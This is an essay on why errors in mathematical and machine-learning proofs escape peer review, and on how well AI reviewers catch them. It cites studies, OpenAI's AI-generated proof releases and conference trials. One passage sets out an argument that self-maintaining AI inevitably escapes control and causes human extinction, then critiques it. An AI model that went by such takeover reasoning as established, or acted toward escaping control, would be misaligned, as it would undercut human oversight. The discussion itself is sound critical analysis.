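The sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters for *Checking Correctness in Mathematical Peer Review* (2024). The editors knew that refereeing doesn't guarantee a correct paper, but they valued it because it adds some certainty that an unrefereed preprint lacks. Referees sometimes disagreed about whether an argument was a proof or had a substantial gap. Publication was often only the first step towards a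 result being accepted, and mathematicians trusted a result more once others had used it for years.

Christian Geist, Benedikt Löwe and Bart Van Kerkhove surveyed editors for *Peer Review and Knowledge by Testimony in Mathematics* (2010) and found that not every editor expected a referee to check every proof in detail.

Line Edslev Andersen interviewed a small number of mathematicians about how they referee for *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020). Authors leave gaps on purpose, since a proof with every step written out would be unreadable. Roughly, a gap is acceptable if an expert could fill it without much trouble. But an author may also skip a step without having worked through it, and the two kinds of gap look the same on the page. Andersen found that refereeing reduces the number of certain deliberate gaps in published proofs, although referees don't work through every line.

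A referee can have decent reasons for trusting a lemma without checking it. Refereeing is unpaid, and a long paper can take months to check. The lemma may use a standard method or resemble one the referee has proved before, and the author may have a good record. The theorem may give the right answer in every simple case the referee tries, although that is evidence for the theorem rather than for the lemma.

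In a 2014 essay, Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medal winner, described finding a mistake in the proof of a key lemma in one of his own papers. He found it around 2000 while lecturing on the paper, which he had written in the early 1990s and which many mathematicians had since studied. He couldn't save the lemma as stated, but a weaker one was enough. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow, comes from an author they trust and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Vidick's Consolidation step, which went unchallenged for seven years, fits this description well.

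### Conference reviewing

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, the largest being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The main text of a paper has a strict page limit, so authors usually put their proofs in an appendix. The NeurIPS checklist asks authors to state every assumption and give a complete proof of each theoretical result. The proof can go in the appendix, and a sketch in the main text is encouraged but not required. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML has required reviewers to read appendices, so a reviewer can follow the rules and never see the key lemma.

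In 2025 ICML asked reviewers on its review form which proofs they had checked, so a reviewer who had checked none could say so. For 2026 ICML also let authors choose between two policies on reviewers' use of AI, neither of which requires reviewers to check proofs. One bans reviewers from using language models, and the other allows some help with understanding the paper and polishing the review.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give several reasons why reviewers miss errors. Reviewers are either volunteers or authors who must review to have their own papers considered. They have a few weeks, but finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. By the paper's count, NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier, and the number of qualified reviewers hasn't kept up.

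NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 26% of 166 papers in 2014 and about 23% of 882 in 2021. In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Because most submissions are rejected, even random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on only about 35% of papers.

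These experiments measured whether committees agree, not whether they are right. Two committees that both skip the appendix will agree about a false theorem.

### A track for refutations

A mathematics journal can publish a correction or retract a paper, as the publisher of Natarajan and Vidick's 2018 paper did. Conferences generally have no editors who can do this. Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier ones. Reviewers would judge each critique, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it challenges.

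In 2022 ICML gave an award to a paper claiming that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects the privacy of the people in it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the theoretical results were meaningless because one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than its conclusion.

The other example is a formula from a 2020 OpenAI paper on training models to summarise text. Suppose a model writes $n$ answers and you keep the one with the highest score. The formula gives the KL divergence between the answers you keep and the model's ordinary answers as

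$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Later papers used the formula to study what happens when a model is pushed too hard towards a high score. But the formula is only an upper bound, and it is exact only if no two answers ever tie. If a model always gives the same answer, keeping the best of four changes nothing and the divergence is 0, but the formula gives 0.64. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the error may often be small, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct value changes the earlier results.

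Much of the evidence for the proposal is anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Some of it comes from their own disputes. For example, Francesco Orabona, who co-wrote the proposal, complained that an award-winning optimisation method was largely eight years old.

Some good refutations already get published. The paper that refuted Adam's convergence proof won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2018. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that reviewers are often either indifferent to the criticized paper or connected to it. That seems to be a bigger problem for small corrections. Few reviewers would take much interest in Tran and Le's repair of one inequality in the proof for AMSGrad, though anyone who relies on that proof needs to know about it.

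A new conference track for refutations might also attract nitpicking and feuds, and refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention researchers who criticised a defence against adversarial examples, then had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues would limit the track to substantial criticisms and start with a pilot. As of late 2026, none of the three big conferences seems to have opened such a track.

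### Errors found after release

Researchers now usually post a paper online before any referee sees it, and sometimes its online readers are better qualified than any referee a journal could recruit. On 10 April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one lattice problem is to find a short route between its points. Governments and companies were preparing to protect their data with codes that rely on such problems being hard even for a quantum computer. Chen claimed a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of these problems.

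Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in step 9 of the algorithm. Chen couldn't fix it. He thanked them both, added a note at the top of the paper saying that the main claim no longer held, and left the rest online in case the ideas were useful elsewhere. Chen had numbered the steps, the stakes were high, and dozens of experts had put aside other work to check the paper. Vidick's own mistake, in a paper that worried fewer readers, had lasted more than six years.

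On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a volume of results that an AI model had produced. The first public complaints were about credit. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller said that the sphere-packing chapter presented an argument from his 2016 paper as its own. OpenAI told the magazine that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates.

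Chapter 6 is about the kind of game used in the proof of MIP\* = RE, with a verifier and two entangled players. Suppose the players can win with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and the verifier makes them play $n$ copies at once. You would expect their chance of winning every copy to shrink exponentially as $n$ grows, but this needs a proof because they can coordinate their answers across copies. Henry Yuen, who co-wrote MIP\* = RE, had proved a slower rate of decrease in 2016.

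The day after the release, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but that he hadn't digested it. He was disappointed that the write-up spent pages on routine preparation and then introduced the crucial step in Section 4 without comment. He wrote that a paper like this would normally make him suspect the authors were hiding something.

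Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki then reported what looked like a reversed condition in one of the chapter's lemmas. The lemma applies when

$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D}\Pr\!\left(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D\right) > \delta.$$

Here $D$ is a set of copies, $W_D$ means that the players win every copy in $D$, and $\overline{W_i}$ means that they lose copy $i$. The condition is that, given $W_D$, the players' chance of losing a copy outside $D$, averaged over those copies, is above $\delta$. At least one of those copies then has a chance of loss above $\delta$, and adding it to $D$ multiplies the chance of winning every copy in $D$ by less than $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, twenty such steps bring that chance below 13%.

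OpenAI's lemma has a bar over $W_i$, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped it. Without the bar, the condition is that the average chance of *winning* is above 10%. Players who always win would meet that condition, and no choice of copies would lower their chance. The lemma without the bar is therefore useless for this purpose, and the objection to that version was reasonable.

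*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains the mistake and withdraws the claim. Anyone who asks an AI system to find errors in a PDF could make the same mistake, so it's worth comparing a suspicious formula with the printed page before announcing an error.

### What the readers of Ten Advances checked

The audit also reviews 18 assessments of the ten chapters. None of them contains a confirmed error in a main result that still stands. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because 18 documents don't mean 18 independent reviewers, and chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one assessment each. One assessment of Chapter 1 recalculated the constant

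$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{e}\right)\approx 0.6044,$$

and got the published value, but its author didn't derive all the estimates that lead up to it.

Chapter 8, which proves an upper bound on the volume of certain shapes, is the most doubtful. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification rather than an error, which seems right, since the reviewer gave no counterexample. The Sienickis contributed to the assessments they summarise, so their audit isn't independent.

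OpenAI also published Lean proofs of the main results, and these contain no `sorry`, but the printed argument in Chapter 8 is still compressed.

Other researchers have proved results that bear on some of the conclusions. In Chapter 7, OpenAI claims that it is hard even to approximate the distance from a given point to a lattice within a factor of $n^{1/400}$. A later preprint by Song raises this factor to nearly $n^{1/8}$. If Song is right and the definitions match, OpenAI's conclusion follows even if its own proof has a gap. In Chapter 4, OpenAI claims an infinite family of counterexamples to a conjecture by Alain Connes. Zhou independently found one pair of groups that refutes the conjecture, which supports only part of OpenAI's claim.

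Two later papers give stronger bounds than Chapter 6. OpenAI's rate of decrease depends on $\varepsilon^{13}$, and *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026), posted eleven days after the release, replaces this with $\varepsilon^3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and leaving aside constants and the number of possible answers, the verifier would need one ten-billionth as many copies. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, reached the cubic rate by a different argument, apart from a sampling procedure taken from Song. Because the argument is different, it is better evidence than a second reader's check of the first argument would be.

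### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic check of all 722. One person spending a week on each would need about 14 years. Specialists have instead begun to use individual results from OpenAI. Jain improves a bound from a separate OpenAI manuscript on the chance that players win a large fraction of the copies of a game, rather than all of them. He treats OpenAI's result as established, but doesn't describe checking its proof or say whether it is one of the 722.

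Chukhin, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *The Greedy Superstring Conjecture Is False*, are more careful with another OpenAI result, a method for combining strings of letters into one string at most twice as long as the shortest possible. They describe the best *published* factor as 2.466 and say that OpenAI has *announced* a factor of 2, which helps readers judge how far to trust the lower figure.

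### Proofs that nobody has refereed

Many arguments that safe AI is impossible never appear in a journal. Forrest Landry published one on his own website, and Remmelt Ellen presented it to AI safety researchers in posts such as *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (2023).

The argument concerns an AI that maintains and reproduces its own hardware. As such a system changes over time, the changes that help it persist and spread will accumulate, whether or not anybody intended them. Machines thrive in different conditions from those that people need to live. No control system can detect and correct every harmful change forever, so conditions eventually shift to suit the machines and people die out.

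The key lemma is that correction must eventually fail. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that digital error correction could preserve an AI's goals for millions of years or more, which gives a reason to doubt the lemma. Suppose an AI keeps three copies of its goals, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corruption per day, and restores them every night by majority vote. If the corruptions are independent, two copies will be corrupted on the same day about once in 900 million years.

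Landry's defenders can reply that this protects the stored goals but not everything the AI learns, or every effect of its factories on the air and water. That's a fair answer, but the question then becomes whether harmful effects build up faster than the AI can notice and reverse them. An argument that some effects will always escape control doesn't settle this, because those effects might be harmless.

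Ellen has complained that researchers react to parts of the argument that sound familiar without following the whole argument. Some researchers have found the writing so hard to follow that reading it didn't seem worth the time. Both complaints are understandable. In 1984 many experts were reluctant to read Louis de Branges's long proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, partly because he had announced wrong proofs before. A seminar in Leningrad worked through the proof with him and confirmed that it was correct.

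But there are far more claimed proofs than seminars to check them, so the author has to do the first part of the work. At a minimum, readers need an exact statement of the conclusion, definitions of its terms, and a list of the assumptions, with the doubtful ones marked. Otherwise there may be nothing to check. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data, whose creators called it private without defining the word. Without a definition, nobody could show that the method had failed. Leaving "safe", "control" or "eventually" undefined can cause the same problem in an impossibility proof.

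A critic of a proof should name the step that fails. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix did this in 2018 for Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which runs to hundreds of pages. They traced their objection to a single statement, Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki rejected the objection, and a journal published the proof in 2021, but other number theorists know which part of it to check.

### Statements about the use of AI

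Authors have started to state what AI did in their research. Chukhin and colleagues use a template from a working group at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science. The template lists six activities. They answer "no" to using AI for asking the research question and "yes" for the other five, which include finding the approach, developing the proofs and checking for bugs.

Below the table, the authors describe how they refuted the conjecture that a simple greedy method, which keeps merging the two strings with the largest overlap, never produces a string more than twice as long as necessary. AI models helped them find examples where the length approaches 2.25, then 2.33 and 2.375 times the shortest possible. Progress stopped until they put their notes from all the sessions in one place, and another model used these to reach 2.4. The authors rewrote the arguments themselves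 and take full responsibility for them.

A reader can check this refutation without trusting anyone, by running the greedy method on a large enough example and comparing the result with the shorter string in the paper. The same paper proves that the greedy method never does worse than a factor of 3, but to check that claim, someone has to read the proof. A "yes" under "checking for bugs" is weak reassurance about the proof, because models that suggest a mistaken step may also fail to flag it.

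The statement by Dreier, Mählmann and colleagues (2026), in *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width*, is more useful to a referee. They first proved their main theorem, about ways of breaking up large networks, without AI. They then asked three models for alternative proofs of two lemmas, adopted some of the suggestions, and wrote the technical text themselves. They name both lemmas, so a referee knows which steps came partly from a model and that the authors could already prove them another way.

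## Experiments on how many proof errors people and AI catch

To measure how many errors referees miss, researchers insert known mistakes into a paper, send it out for review, and count how many each referee reports. Interviews with referees show how they work but don't measure how many errors they miss.

The best-known results come from medicine. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* a paper with eight planted weaknesses, and the average reviewer commented on two. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent the same journal's reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. Reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, and training them made little difference.

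These figures are hard to apply to proofs. One of Schroter's planted errors was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, which a trained reader can recognise without following the rest of the paper. A false lemma can look just like a true one until somebody works through it. A reviewer can also reject a medical paper after noticing any one of several faults. A reviewer with an independent 25% chance of noticing each fault will notice at least one of eight about 90% of the time, but will miss the only faulty step in a proof 75% of the time.

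Experts also disagree about what counts as an error in a proof. Matthew Inglis and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus proof was valid. The proof takes the rule for integrating $x^k$, which works for every $k$ except −1, and lets $k$ approach −1 to get the integral of $1/x$. The answer is right, but the proof doesn't justify swapping the limit and the integral. Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the proof, and most of those still did after hearing the objection. A study of proof errors therefore needs more than one expert to decide which steps are wrong.

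### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues reported using OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published papers from ICLR (2018–2025), NeurIPS (2021–2025) and the journal TMLR (2022–2025). One run of the model listed possible mistakes, and another tried to remove the false alarms.

The checker flagged 4.7 mistakes per paper on average, more than half of them in the mathematics. The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and for ICLR from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. TMLR's average rose only from 5.0 to 5.5.

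Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the checker's flags by hand and confirmed 263, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, was 83%. To measure its recall, the share of real mistakes that it flags, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both figures held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6 = 6.5 mistakes.

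That estimate is uncertain because the 316 flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported something serious, and because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Inferring an upward trend also requires assuming that the checker is equally accurate on old and new papers. Longer appendices can't fully explain the trend, because the NeurIPS figures still rise if the checker reads only the first ten pages.

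Most of the mistakes were harmless. One paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Another had an equals sign where its proof needed "at most", and the checker suggested a correct repair. The human checkers classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. The AI checker classed 76 as substantive, and 62 mistakes were on both lists.

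One mistake that did matter was in a theorem about neural networks that read graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The theorem was that the network never gives two different graphs the same summary, and the proof assumed that if two summaries match, the nodes must match too. In the counterexample, one graph has two unlinked nodes labelled 0 and 2, and another has two labelled 1 and 3. The network swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, then pools the labels from before and after the swap, so both graphs get the summary 0, 1, 2, 3. The AI checker identified the bad step, and a person built the counterexample.

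In a paper on control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The proof used a model's average error on random actions to bound its error on whatever actions a controller chooses. But a model can be accurate on almost every action and badly wrong on the one the controller always picks.

### Planted errors and false alarms

Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah ran an early test of this kind on AI in 2023. They wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error in each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. Current models do much better, at least on errors in formulas.

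*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 91% of the mathematical errors in the machine-learning papers and 76% in the astrophysics papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a one-sentence request for a referee report, caught 11% and 2%, respectively. An error-detection rate for AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and the prompt.

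The AI reviewers also read clean copies of the papers. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of all flags were false alarms, but flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

This is hard to reconcile with the 83% precision in *To Err Is Human*. The two studies used different papers, models and ways of checking the flags. Bianchi and colleagues checked them by hand, while Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematical ones with a module of Skepthical, their own AI reviewer and one of the twelve systems in the test. The module relies on algebra software, so it may have dismissed some real errors of reasoning. The true false-alarm rate for mathematics is uncertain.

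Even a good checker can raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a paper has 40 lemmas, one of them false, and a checker catches 90% of false lemmas but wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average it raises 0.9 correct flags and 1.95 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

The planted errors are also rather artificial. In the audit, the mathematical ones ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to an equation whose units make no sense. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) includes "surface errors" that a reader can catch within a single equation. A reader can't find a missing lemma by checking single equations, because every equation may be correct. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, acknowledges that nobody knows how well results on planted errors carry over to natural ones.

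AI reviewers did much worse at catching errors in a paper's findings, results or conclusions. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one such error planted in it, and the best AI reviewer caught 27%. The systems in this test used different and mostly smaller models, so the kind of error doesn't explain the whole gap between 27% and 91%.

### Real errors and conference trials

Testing on natural errors avoids this artificiality. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors. Google's tool, PAT, found 26 of the 29 by splitting each paper into sections and using more computation on the harder ones. The errors were already public and PAT can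 search the web, so the published corrections may have helped it. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms PAT raised on these papers.

In November 2025, Google offered an earlier version of PAT to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. Participation was voluntary, and the organisers promised not to show the AI reviews to the committee (Woodruff, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*). By the end, authors had enrolled more than 80% of the submitted papers (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*).

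*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes the prompt Google's researchers used to have the model check each proof. The model writes a review, criticises its own findings, revises the review, and criticises it again before writing the final version. The researchers used this prompt because simply asking the model to check a proof often produces superficial reviews or invented errors.

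Of 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. One author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new material to repair. Only 55.8% of respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact, but 97% would use PAT again, which makes sense if an author can dismiss a false alarm in minutes.

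At ICML in January 2026, 35.4% of 733 respondents reported a significant theoretical error. Google suggests that ICML papers are less rigorous because ICML isn't a theory conference. About 4,500 papers received feedback, according to ICML, so most authors didn't respond, and those whose papers had a serious error may have been more likely to. The surveys also can't measure recall, because nobody knows which errors PAT missed.

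### Judging whole proofs

Some 2026 benchmarks test whether AI models can tell if a proof is valid, and include correct proofs to measure false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a system that checks one step at a time. It caught the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of eleven valid ones. Ten proofs is a small sample, so a checker that catches 75% of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

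One of the three false alarms is debatable. The proof needed certain numbers to be positive, but the stated definition allowed them to be zero. The benchmark counts the objection as wrong because experts in that field normally assume these numbers are positive.

*SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from withdrawn ICLR 2026 submissions. The model scored the severity of each proof's worst flaw from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as a serious objection. It raised serious objections to 12 of the 17 proofs that the conference's reviewers had faulted and to 2 of the 13 they had called correct. *SnapJudge* told the model in its prompt that finding slips "proves nothing" and that a score of 9 or 10 requires a counterexample to the claim itself, because an author can replace a faulty step. This is Lakatos's distinction between local and global counterexamples, and it's a good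 way to stop a model from treating minor slips as fatal flaws.

AI judges may also assume that the theorem they're given is true. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) is to prove an "if and only if" statement that is false in one direction. A solver gave a valid counterexample to the false part. DeepSeek-V3 awarded 0.75 out of 1, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview awarded 0.9, taking off marks because the question probably called for a proof. A paper that confidently states a false theorem in its abstract could fool a judge like this.

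### Four flawed economics papers

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked AI models about four published papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. These were the models' first answers:

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted the result, but wanted more detail |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Accepted | Accepted, but noted an unjustified step | Found the error |
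| Miao and Wang (2018) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Accepted | Accepted | Found the error |

Kocherlakota's proof assumed that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence $\sin\sqrt t$ is a counterexample because it swings between −1 and 1 forever while its steps shrink toward zero. By $t = 10{,}000$, each step is at most about 0.005. ChatGPT found a similar counterexample at once and proved the original result another way. Gemini and Claude found counterexamples only after Toda challenged them.

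Tirole's error was harder to find. The proof assumes that as one term shrinks to zero, the interest rate approaches its level in a simpler economy without that term. But the interest rate could rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks toward zero. ChatGPT acknowledged this after Toda asked about that exact inference, and eventually produced a valid counterexample. Gemini defended the proof through several challenges and accepted the error only when Toda uploaded the published correction.

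ChatGPT found two true errors from the opening prompt, so Toda's abstract goes too far in saying that no model located one without substantial human guidance. But both corrections had been public for years and may have been in its training data. The prompts also named the faulty proposition, which a referee with a forty-page paper would have to find first. For Tirole's paper, Toda switched off ChatGPT's memory and web search, and ChatGPT's counterexample differed from the published one, but a draft of the correction had been online since July 2025.

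The experiment also included no correct proofs, so a model that claimed to find a gap in every proof would have scored four out of four. Toda did not test whether the models would also back down when someone challenged a valid step.

### The untested interpretation step

Miao and Wang's paper comes closest to an error of interpretation. Toda argues that they claim to explain stock-price "bubbles" in the sense of the earlier literature, while their equations describe something else. (Miao and Wang have published a reply.) The alleged mismatch resembles the two meanings of $\mathcal{D}$ in the Ingenia proof. But Toda's prompt gave the standard definition of a bubble and asked whether Miao and Wang's model satisfied it, so the AI models didn't have to notice that the definition was in doubt.

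*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also comes close. Some of its planted errors exaggerate a claim, for example by changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". A reviewer can catch that by looking at the results, but to catch a faulty interpretation step, the reviewer has to work out what a theorem's definitions cover and compare that with the headline claim.

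None of these experiments measured whether reviewers catch an unproven key lemma in a paper claiming that AI is impossible, uncontrollable or safe. Zubeldia and colleagues left out interpretive judgement because it is hard to quantify. A less well-known experiment may have tested this, but a large-scale test would still be worth running.

Such a test could start with new, correct theorems about AI and make three versions of each paper. Suppose the theorem is that no fast method can learn from every source of data. The first version has an accurate abstract. The second has the same theorem and proof, but the result is misstated in the abstract as "no fast method can learn human behaviour". The third has the accurate abstract but a false lemma in the proof. Researchers could then compare how often reviewers catch each kind of error.

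Each reviewer would agree in advance to receive a test paper at some point, and would then see one version. On a form, the reviewer would state what the theorem proves and list any unjustified steps. For the version with the inflated abstract, a report would count as a catch only if it identified the jump from every source of data to human behaviour, so a general complaint about overclaiming wouldn't count. Two experts would mark the reports without knowing which version each reviewer had read.

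The experiment needs the accurate version to measure false alarms, because some reviewers object to any theoretical result that it doesn't apply to real AI. If 50% of reviewers made this objection to the inflated abstract and 30% made it to the accurate one, only the 20-point difference would be evidence that they had noticed the error. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 93 independent reviews of each version.

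Half of the papers should claim that AI is safe and half that something about it is impossible. Reviewers should say beforehand which conclusions they expect to be true, since people may check a welcome conclusion less carefully. AI models could take the same test if the theorems were new to them. The Ingenia theorem would be a poor choice because a model could repeat Guerzhoy's published critique.
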